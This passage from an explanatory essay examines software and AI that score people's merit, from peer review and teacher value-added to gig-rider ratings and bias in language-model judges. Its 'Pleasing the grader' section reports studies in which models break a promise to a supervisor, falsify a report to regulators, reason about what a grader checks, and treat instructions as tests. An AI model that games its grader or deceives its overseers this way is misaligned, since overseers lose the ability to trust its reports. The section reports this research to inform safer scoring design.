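The committee members' answers are more informative about judging merit. About 47 percent agreed that the AI raised concerns a person would have had trouble finding, and 49 percent agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it changed their view of the paper. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini focused more than human reviewers on technical work and experiments, and less on novelty and clarity.

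Another conference, ICLR, used AI to advise reviewers in 2025. In a randomised experiment on about 20,000 reviews, a model suggested improvements, and 27 percent of the reviewers who received them updated their reviews. Some reviewers had already been using AI on their own. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that found AI help in at least 15.8 percent of one year's ICLR reviews. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, and made acceptance slightly more likely. Authors whose reviewers happened to use AI therefore had a small advantage unrelated to their work.

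Most tests of AI reviewers measure how closely a model's review resembles a human one. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong skill to test. They instead inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 conference papers and checked whether review systems found them. They also mapped how the claims in each paper depend on each other, to tell a contradiction in the main result from one in a minor detail. The systems found more of the errors close to a paper's main claims. Real mistakes may be harder to find than the inserted ones, because human raters thought about a third of a sample of the inserted passages didn't fit well with the surrounding sentences.

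Testing whether a model can find contradictions in a paper avoids a problem that affects every correlation with expert scores. A contradiction is either in the paper or not, so a test can show that a model found one the human reviewers missed. No comparable test can settle whether a paper deserves three stars or four, so even if a model is excellent at finding contradictions, there may be no particular reason to trust its star ratings.

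### Why the UK's next assessment keeps AI out of grading

The REF has an incentive to automate, since the 2021 exercise cost £471 million. But in the next one, REF 2029, people will judge quality and panels may use AI only for internal administration, according to *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), a consultancy's summary of the rules published in November 2026. The rules also limit the use of citation data. Panels in the sciences and medicine will use it to differing degrees, but only one social science panel will, and no arts and humanities panels will.

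Academics seem to oppose using AI to assess research. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* describes a survey of almost 400 academics and other university staff. Three-quarters strongly disagreed with panels using AI to assess research, and two-thirds strongly disagreed with universities using it to assess their own papers beforehand.

The round after 2029 may be different. At a conference in December 2026, Salmon found growing though not unanimous support for changing it (*An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*, 2026). The funders are cautious about what role AI should have. In Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), Catriona Firth of Research England, which helps run the exercise, said it would not adopt anything radically different without testing it first, given how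 much money is at stake. She also expected it to be hard to make AI tools socially acceptable.

The REF 2029 (2025) guidance also says that the exercise is moving from assessing individuals towards assessing institutions and teams, which fits the evidence on averaging quite well. If panels ever used a model, its unrelated errors would largely cancel out across a department of 50 people, but its shared errors would remain. Those errors could cause a nursing department that relies on questionnaires to lose money.

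The rules for panels also don't cover the earlier step in which universities choose the papers they will submit. HEPI's *Generative AI and the REF*, from a higher education think tank, reports that universities already use AI in their preparations, mostly without announcing it. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*, which presents the same research, recommends that every university publish a policy. Some already have one. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI to help with modelling and editing but requires people to make every decision about quality. At a university without such a rule, a model could screen out a good paper before anyone on a national panel could read it.

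## What happens when software rates people's work?

The UK may be moving towards assessing universities and teams, but most employers still rate individuals, and software now produces some of the ratings. The most serious attempt to measure what one person's work does for others comes from American schools. They test most pupils every year, so they have a record of how those pupils were doing before a teacher took over.

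### What a teacher adds

Teacher value-added is an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores, compared with what the same pupils would probably have scored with an average teacher. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, use a model that, in simplified form, splits the test score of pupil $i$, taught by teacher $j$, into three parts:

$$A_i = \beta X_i + \mu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

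Here $\beta X_i$ is the score we would predict from the pupil's earlier results and family background, $\mu_j$ is the teacher's effect, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. To estimate $\mu_j$, we subtract each pupil's predicted score from their actual score and average the results over the class. If 25 pupils have a predicted average of 60 and an actual average of 63, the estimate is +3. One pupil's bad night's sleep hardly affects this average, but noise from a building site outside the exam room affects every pupil and lowers the teacher's estimate, even though the teacher didn't cause it.

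Chetty and colleagues linked school records from a large city to tax records for about a million children, then compared pupils with similar backgrounds whose teachers had different value-added scores. One year with a teacher whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average teacher and one who beats 84 percent of colleagues) raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by 1.3 percent. It also raised college attendance at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent. Few scores of merit have such good evidence that they track something people care about beyond the score itself.

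They also estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise each class's total lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value. That assumes the district knows who the worst teachers are. If it has to identify them from three years of test data, the gain falls to $185,000, because some of the teachers it replaces were only unlucky. About 3 percent of the elementary maths teachers ranked in the bottom 5 percent on such data are better than the median. A school district may find that error rate acceptable, but those teachers would lose their jobs for no good reason.

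### The dispute over bias

Pupils don't end up with teachers at random. Parents who push for a particular teacher may also help more with homework, and the teacher then gets credit for the parents' work. To test for this, Chetty and colleagues looked at what happened when teachers moved. When a strong teacher left a school, the next year's pupils did worse by about as much as the scores predicted.

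Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced these results with data from North Carolina but found that the test was flawed. When teachers moved, the preparation of the incoming pupils tended to change too. After adjusting for this, Rothstein estimated that the variance of the bias in value-added scores is perhaps 10 to 35 percent of the variance of teachers' real effects. Taking square roots, the typical bias in test points is about a third to three fifths as large as the typical real difference between teachers. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in an article also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, replied that Rothstein's criticisms of their methods are not valid.

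The two sides agree on more than this suggests, since even at Rothstein's upper figure most of the variation reflects real differences in teaching. The link to earnings is less certain. For college attendance, the estimate from teacher moves was almost the same as the one from comparing similar pupils (0.86 points against 0.82), but there were too few data to test earnings using teacher moves. The 1.3 percent figure therefore depends on controlling for the right pupil characteristics, and Rothstein found that such long-run results change with the choice of controls.

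Scores also vary from year to year. Suppose one year's scores correlate at 0.5 with the next year's. A teacher who scores two standard deviations below average this year then has about one chance in eight of scoring that low again next year, and the same chance of scoring above average. If a district fired teachers after a single bad year, most of them would have scored higher the next year.

Neither side's data show what happens once jobs depend on the scores. Teachers would then have reason to shift effort towards tested skills, and Chetty and colleagues themselves say value-added is useful only if its signal doesn't get much weaker when districts use it to evaluate teachers.

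### Houston's secret scores

Houston's school district used value-added scores bought from SAS, a software company, to rate teachers from 2011 to 2015. For most of that time, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. Nine teachers and their union sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), described how the system worked.

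SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the score was, and the district sorted the results into five grades. Anything below −2 meant "well below" average. The grade therefore depended on both how far a class fell short and how precisely the shortfall was measured. If a teacher's pupils fall 3 points short of expectations and the standard error is 2, the ratio is −1.5, which is "below". If a colleague has the same shortfall but twice as many pupils, the standard error drops to about 1.4 and the ratio to −2.1, which is "well below". If the errors follow a bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will also land below −2 by chance in any given year.

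The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether they met this goal. In practice, 20 to 25 percent of those teachers left each year. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom observation ratings with the value-added scores, which the district denied. If the teachers were right, the appraisal had lost its only independent check, because a bad score would have led to a bad observation rating that seemed to confirm it.

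Nobody in Houston could verify the teachers' scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not audit the scores it received. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would have. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but told teachers that it would not correct them promptly. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

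The court compared this to an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. The controllers had a right to test the samples themselves, and the court reasoned that the teachers likewise had a right to test their scores. The judge let this claim go forward and rejected the others, including the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to judge teachers rationally. The court held that governments may use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that there was fairly good evidence that the scores reflect a teacher's effect on test results. The ruling therefore protected teachers from SAS's calculation errors, but not from scores that were calculated correctly and still misleading.

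In October 2017 the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. According to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), this ended such dismissals in practice, since the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. One plaintiff, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning teacher whom the system had rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reported that teachers' unions had filed more than a dozen similar lawsuits around the country.

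### Riders who missed a shift

Houston's teachers at least had contracts that entitled them to a hearing. Delivery riders can lose work without anyone formally dismissing them, because apps may hand out shifts and orders based on how often riders accept orders, whether they turn up, and what customers think of them.

Deliveroo's system in Italy, nicknamed Frank, scored riders on reliability and participation (Fondazione Marco Biagi, *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, 2020). Riders with the highest scores chose their shifts first. Geiger's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm* (2021) reported that riders' reliability scores fell if they failed to cancel a booked shift at least 24 hours before it started. If riders earned participation by working the busy shifts, a low score could also be hard to raise, because low scorers chose last and had fewer chances to work those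 shifts.

Three unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system was discriminatory. It treated all late absences alike, whether the rider had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike, although the law protects some of these reasons (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy* lists sickness, emergencies and strikes). The rule was especially hard on strikers. They could avoid losing points by cancelling a day ahead, but this gave the company time to find replacements, so the strike would have had little effect.

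The court ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm, publicise the decision and pay €50,000, according to IOE's *Italy*, a summary from an international employers' organisation. Deliveroo responded that the ruling concerned an optional booking system it no longer used.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that a score is fair if it applies the same rule to everyone, as Deliveroo's did. To treat absences differently, Deliveroo would have to ask riders why they were away, and it would then hold records of their illnesses and strikes. The least intrusive remedy is probably to let riders state that an absence was protected without giving details, and accept that some will lie.

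In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho had not properly explained its scoring to riders, made sure the results were accurate, or given riders a way to have a person review decisions that cut them off from work. The EU's Platform Work Directive now addresses human review of such decisions. The authority also told Foodinho to prevent customer and restaurant feedback from leading to discrimination. In 2024 it fined the company another €5 million, in a case that began after Foodinho's system sent an automatic message deactivating the account of a rider who had died in a road accident while working.

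### Competing to use the most AI

Office workers have started to get such scores too, and one of the newest scores tracks how much AI they use. In early 2026 a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked how many tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) each of the company's more than 85,000 employees used. It displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user averaged 281 billion, roughly 400 times as much. At $5 per million tokens, that person's use would have cost more than $1.4 million.

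Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals on the leaderboard. It was taken down two days after the press reported on it. Its creator said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal. Meta also kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, recounts that Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. This is a warning for anyone who plans to publish scores and promise that nothing depends on them. Meta employees would have had even more reason to worry, since the company's head of personnel had announced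 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for employees in 2026.

Counting tokens seems harmless enough as a way to get reluctant people to try a new tool for a month, but after that it mostly measures spending. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, was concerned about the leaderboards but pointed out that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. But this engineer may use many tokens because he has many good ideas to try, in which case getting a weaker colleague to use as many would mainly raise the bill. Because tokens cost money, an engineer who solves a problem with a tenth of the tokens has done better work, but ranks lower on the leaderboard.

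### AI in the annual appraisal

How often AI drafts or informs appraisals is harder to find out. ResumeBuilder, a company that sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,342 American managers in 2025, and about 60 percent said they used AI to make decisions about the people who report to them. Such companies publish surveys partly to attract attention, and the answers could cover anything from tidying up a paragraph to choosing whom to lay off. An OECD survey from the same year is more careful but broader in scope. It found that 90 percent of American firms and 40 percent of Japanese ones used at least one tool that automates some part of a manager's job, including tools that only schedule shifts. Neither figure shows how many employees have had an appraisal in which a model chose the rating.

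A language model can weaken an appraisal even if it only writes the justification and the manager chooses the rating. Employers ask managers to justify ratings in writing partly because a manager who has no good reasons will struggle to write a justification. A language model removes that difficulty, because it can write a convincing paragraph for a rating of 3 or 5 from the same file.

### What a cap on top ratings does

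Employers are interested in software partly because they believe managers rate staff too kindly. HR Grapevine (2026) reported that in the US federal government, nearly two thirds of staff below the senior executive level got a 4 or a 5 out of 5 between fiscal 2022 and 2024, and only 0.6 percent got below a 3. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, attributes this to supervisors who inflate ratings to avoid confrontation, much as employers on the online labour market did with their freelancers.

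OPM's remedy is a forced ranking, which limits how many people can get a high rating however well they all perform. In July 2026, Kupor announced in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* that OPM was lifting a ban on the practice that had stood for more than 30 years. The same rules stop employees from challenging their ratings through grievance procedures. In late September, days before the fiscal year ended, OPM limited ratings of 4 and 5 to 40 percent of employees for that year, calling the limit "a ceiling, not a target" (Federal News Network, *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees*, 2026). Human managers still do the rating, but a cap would affect a language model's scores in the same way.

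Whether the cap is fair depends on how inflated the old ratings were. If the two thirds of employees who were rated 4 or 5 all deserved it, a 40 percent cap takes the rating away from two in five of them. If only half of them deserved it, they make up a third of employees, and the cap need not hurt any of them. Ratings given under the cap can't show which case is true, because at most 40 percent of them will be high either way.

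Small teams make this worse. Suppose that exactly 40 percent of an agency's staff deserve a high rating, scattered at random among teams of five, and that each team can give out two. In 32 percent of teams, three or more people will deserve one. Across the agency, about a fifth of the deserving employees will miss out, while other teams have unused ratings. The Treasury Department raised this objection when OPM consulted agencies on its plan, and also asked whether a team of mediocre performers would still get its share of top ratings. OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) lets the share vary between offices, as long as the agency as a whole stays under the cap. But panels of managers must then decide whether an accountant in one office did better than a lawyer in another, and most of those managers will not have worked with either.

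The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned that forced ranking risks "turning colleagues into competitors" and discourages people from mentoring each other. OPM replied that managers should remind employees that they will be evaluated only on their own work, according to Government Executive's *Agencies internally pan OPM’s bid to overhaul federal performance management* (2026). That is true of the first step, in which supervisors following the manual judge performance before anyone considers the cap. It is no longer true once more people qualify than the cap allows. An employee who teaches a colleague to do excellent work may then lose a rating of 4 to that colleague, which could not happen if ratings had no cap.

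A cap also changes what a rating means. *NASA FY26 Performance Expectations and Standards* (Cowing, 2026) published a memo in which NASA's deputy administrator told staff that a 3 "remains NASA's rigorous baseline of excellence" and that the agency would use set criteria when it had to "rebalance" ratings. Someone who got a 4 last year and a 3 this year can't tell whether their work got worse or fewer 4s were available, so the rating is no longer useful as feedback. Some staff may respond by doing less. *IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026) reported that an IRS division was warning employees against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they got lower ratings this year.

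### Whose work is it?

All of these ratings are based on the assumption that the person who gets the score did the work. OPM's manual suggests that supervisors ask whether the organisation would have achieved the same outcome without the employee. This is a good way to judge contribution, but AI makes the question much harder to answer.

Suppose an analyst produces 50 reports a month with the help of an AI system. Without it she would produce 10. The AI system would produce 35 usable reports if nobody supervised it, and a typical colleague using the same system would produce 48. Her contribution could be any of these:

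| What we count | Reports |
|---|---|
| Everything she hands in | 50 |
| What she adds to the AI system working alone | 15 |
| What she could do without it | 10 |
| What she adds compared with a typical colleague who uses it | 2 |

The Shapley value would credit her with 12.5 reports and the AI system with 37.5. None of these answers is wrong. The last is the most useful to an employer deciding whether to replace her, and the third may be the fairest measure of her skill at writing reports. But an appraisal can include only one number, and most employers will probably use the first because it is the easiest to count.

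Her score can also fall even if she works as hard and as well as before. If next year's AI system can produce 45 reports alone and she still hands in 50, what she adds drops from 15 to 5. Teacher value-added scores have a similar weakness, since each teacher's score depends on how well other teachers do, but teachers as a group don't improve that much in a year.

Employers also decide how much AI each person gets. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. An equally skilled engineer at a company with no such budget would get less done. If managers give the biggest budgets to the people they already rate highly, the extra AI will help those people live up to their ratings, as the laboratory did for the young researcher whose high score won it for her. A fair comparison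 would have to correct for the budget, as value-added measures correct for pupils' earlier results. To do that, employers would need far more data than most of them have about what each person achieves with more or less AI.

Counting output also misses the work of rejecting misleading drafts, which may be the most valuable thing people do when they work with AI. If the analyst reads 50 drafts and throws one out because it would have misled the company, she hands in 49. A count would lower her score for this, and a language-model judge that read only the finished reports could not detect it.

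## What can go wrong inside an AI system that judges people?

A language-model judge could still go wrong even if everyone told the truth about their work and every record were complete. Training leaves models with biases that their developers never chose, such as the preference for famous universities in the test of AI peer review. Most studies of these biases concern lives, grammar or computer code rather than merit, so their effect on a score has to be inferred.

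### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out what language models value from the choices they make. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. For $N$ units of a good $X$, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted the curve

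$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

where $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit and $a_X$ is how fast utility grows with the number. Two amounts trade evenly when their utilities are equal. Suppose that $a$ is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and that $b$ is 2.3 for Japanese lives and 0 for American ones. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because $\ln(10) \approx 2.3$.

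Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also favoured its own wellbeing over that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI picked these numbers. The largest models chose consistently, with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that models have real value systems.

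Because of the logarithm, a modest error in estimating $b$ can double the rates. If $b$ for Japanese lives were 3.0 instead of 2.3, the rate would be 20 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The curve also implies that going from 10 lives to 100 adds no more than going from 1 to 10. A scorer that gave credit this way would give a surgeon no more credit for saving the 11th through 100th patients than for saving the 2nd through 10th, and few committees would choose such a rule.

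### Are the exchange rates real?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format had produced the result. They gave GPT-4o pairs from the same 11 countries and a five-point scale whose midpoint meant "no preference", and it chose the midpoint for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, the unequal preferences returned. They averaged the ratings instead of fitting a curve, so this isn't an exact replication, but their findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-4o has "deeply ingrained biases" about whose life matters.

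It is less reassuring about scoring, because a model that has to rank 500 applicants can't answer "no preference". Whatever influences a forced choice could also influence the ranking.

Small changes to a question can also change a model's answer. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words, models' survey answers often moved by more than the typical difference between countries. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found systematic differences between models' answers on a rating scale and their answers in their own words. Asking which state of the world a model would "prefer" is also ambiguous, since it could mean which news is more welcome or whom to save.

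Mazeika later wrote in an online discussion that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. If so, an owner can remove much of the problem by letting the judge reason. But reasoning doesn't always help. In the study of trade-offs between income and a longer life, it moved GPT-5.4's answers further from people's.

Newer models' preferences still vary with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes and let them reason before choosing. They presented the choices in different tasks, such as a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes held, but the exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A rate of 4 to 1 in one task might therefore be about 10 to 1 in another, or 1.6 to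 1. In a companion test, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "cooler people". Changing the task made a significant difference in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the much smaller Llama model had the steadier preferences of the two.

It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work when that work serves an outcome they rank highly, such as saving people of one religion or country over another. Blind comparisons of 8,400 pairs of outputs showed no such effect. This is reassuring for tasks such as writing code, but less so for judging people, because a model can favour someone in the score it gives without working any harder.

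The experiments show that models can give lopsided answers to forced choices, and that the answers depend heavily on the setting. It is uncertain whether the same weights would appear in a score of someone's merit. Whoever runs a scheme could lower the risk by removing nationality and religion from the files, allowing ties, and measuring the weights in the exact task the model will perform. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) also proposes nudging a model towards each group in turn and comparing how far its choices shift, since the choices of a model that looks neutral may shift more easily in one direction.

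Mazeika and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, retraining a model until its utilities match those of a citizens' assembly. In their trial this reduced political bias, and the change carried over to new questions. But they simulated the assembly from census profiles, so a town that wanted to say its residents had chosen the weights would have to convene a real one.

### Mixing up kinds of merit

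A committee that asks for separate marks for care and discovery assumes the judge can keep them apart. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models can separate moral value from two other kinds of value, good grammar and price. They wrote 17 sentences about deeds ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's moral and grammatical ratings of the sentences were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05, but the correlation was 0.40 for the open model Gemma 3 27B.

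Some of the ratings look absurd. On a scale from −10 to +10, the small model Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

For price, Cho and colleagues put an irrelevant object into each scene, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked for the economic value. The objects' real prices had almost nothing to do with the morality of the deeds, but the models' ratings did:

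| Model | Correlation of its economic ratings with people's moral ratings | Correlation of its economic ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Unlike the grammar test, this second test has no human baseline and its ratings are ambiguous, so it is weaker evidence. The models had to rate the economic value of the whole sentence, not just the watch, and a person might reasonably think that a donated kidney has economic value too.

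Morality distorted the ratings of grammar and price, but grammatical errors and expensive watches hardly affected the moral ratings, which closely matched people's. Large closed models did not show the effect in their answers, although some of their smaller versions did. A town that used one of the best models to rate kindness would therefore have little reason to worry about this fault.

The danger is greater when someone wants a narrow judgment of skill and uses a cheap model. If an accountant's file mentions a bitter divorce, the model might score their accounting lower. This is an extrapolation, because the test used single sentences, not personnel files. The risk is easy to guard against by showing the model only the evidence relevant to each score.

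Cho and colleagues also found a partial fix. They located the direction in a model's internal activity that tracks morality and reversed it while the model rated prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the model's ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. An employer who rents a closed model can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internals.

### The same mistake everywhere

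Human judges disagree, which is unfair to people who get only one chance but lets others seek a second opinion. Language models may disagree less. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people around the world. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Most of the models they examined closely differed more from every country than the two most different countries differed from each other. The answers of 11 of 21 models also varied less than those of people within any one country.

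The last figure is less striking than it sounds, because asking one model the same question many times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than like polling a nation, and one person's answers would also vary less than a nation's. The clustering of different models is better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that models' utilities grow more alike as the models get more capable, perhaps because they learn from overlapping text. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) found strong agreement between models that rated descriptions of people. The models ranked the descriptions in close to the same order as people did, but with a wider gap between the highest and lowest ratings.

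Models with similar values can still have different biases. In a hiring task in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), models were less likely to hire men than women, although people showed no such effect. Llama and Mistral models also favoured African American applicants over white ones, while Qwen models leaned slightly the other way. An employer who averaged the results from all three would cancel some of the racial bias but keep the bias against men. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found that gender bias in moral judgments varies widely between models. Newer models also share some biases but not others. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured Muslims in moral dilemmas, by 3.5 to 7.3 percentage points, but only DeepSeek leaned strongly against Hispanic people, by 15.8 points.

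Shared errors matter even if the average accuracy stays the same. Suppose that a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects one good applicant in five:

| Who judges the ten applications | Average number of wrong rejections | Chance that all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges whose errors are unrelated | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Five models with unrelated errors, each used by two employers | 2 | 1 in 3,000 |
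| Five models that share half of their errors | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| One model for all ten | 2 | 1 in 5 |

An employer that tested the model on its own applicants would see the same 20 percent error rate in every row. Someone would have to follow applicants from one employer to the next to see the harm. If all ten employers use the same model, most good applicants get ten offers, but one in five gets none, however many times they apply.

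The third row shows why buying from several vendors may not help much. If all five models undervalue the same kind of career, people who had that career can't get a fair score from any of them. The first row is idealised, since real human judges share prejudices too. The best protection is probably a judge whose errors have a different source, such as a person who reads the file before seeing the model's score. Adding such a judge brings back some of the inconsistency the model was supposed to remove.

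### Pleasing the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each answer and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do the job well or to work out what the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training, and trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and company leaders who want honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished.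 A model that follows its developers should become more honest in the first case, and one that follows the grader should become more honest in the second.

The test was a coding job in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish only by using it. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The difference was smaller for an early copy, which broke the promise 40 percent and 24 percent of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, had the same pattern of results.

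Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those attributed to users, company leaders and an invented EU law. Their choices among the other three changed much less, so the shift wasn't just a growing tendency to act on anything they read.

These results come from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, of a model that is now well behind the best. The extra documents may have changed the models in other ways. But newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check.

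The research did not cover models that score people, so applying its findings to scorers is an inference. Suppose that a town trains a scorer by having a panel approve or reject its verdicts. The panel knows the standard but also tends to favor well-known residents and confident explanations. A scorer that predicts the panel's reaction will get more approval than one that applies the standard, and the panel will see nothing wrong because it likes every verdict it checks. Once the panel stops checking, nobody knows what the scorer will do. X's AI writer of fact-checking notes already faces a similar incentive to please its raters.

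The grader may also have faults. Developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and gives each new answer a number. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The scores differed a lot, even between models from the same developer. The models also gave low scores to the names of some groups, including "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of training against offensive text, in which those words often appear. These were fairly small open models scoring one-word answers, and nobody has shown that the low scores carry over to verdicts on people. But a scorer trained with such a grader could learn the same pattern.

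More training of the same kind may not help. A model that gives the answers the grader favors gets full marks whenever the grader is right, so training doesn't correct it. A better check is to test the scorer on cases whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as conference papers in which researchers planted contradictions. The owner could also repeat the experiment on the scorer by training two copies on opposite descriptions of the panel's taste and comparing their verdicts. Telling the scorer what the panel likes would be easier but less reliable, because GPT-5.5 treated a similar instruction as a test and adjusted its answer.

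### A reputation nobody designed

A town could end up scoring its residents without ever deciding to. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe how this could happen in a welfare system where AI agents handle claims. The case is conceptual, and as far as they know, no welfare system yet uses interacting agents of this kind. They don't claim that one inevitably will.

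The scenario begins with one agency's agent, which rates a claim as "high risk" partly because of the claimant's postcode. It passes the label to the employment service and the tax office, but not the data behind it. Their agents, which rely on similar data and methods, reach the same conclusion and treat the label as confirmation. Inspectors visit the claimant more often and so find more mistakes, which makes the label look correct, as happens with other scores that change what they predict. Over time the agents settle into shared habits about whom to trust, and the claimant has a bad reputation that no official approved.

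Agreement between such agents is worth much less than it appears. Suppose that 2 percent of claimants commit fraud, and that an agent flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of honest claimants. After one flag, the chance of fraud is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 14\%$$

Three independent flags would raise the probability that the person was flagged correctly from 14 to 91 percent. If the second and third agents only repeat the first, the probability stays at 14 percent, but an official who sees three flags may well act as if it were 91.

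Parts of this have already happened with simpler software. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, operated only in poor neighbourhoods. It could send its risk labels to other agencies, and it did not tell the people concerned. The later steps, in which agents develop their own norms about people, are much more speculative and are based on laboratory work with artificial agents. Darius and colleagues also expect the burden to fall unevenly. Wealthier people could keep their own AI agents separate from the rest of their data, while anyone who depends on housing aid or school grants has to share their data with the state.

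The obvious safeguard is to attach a source, date and reasons to each label, so that an agent could recognise three copies of the same judgment and count them once. An expiry date would keep an old mistake from affecting someone for years. The claimant would also need a way to correct the label at the agency that issued it, and the correction would have to reach every agency that received a copy, or the next agent would pass the old label back.

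## Who has the authority to rank people by merit?

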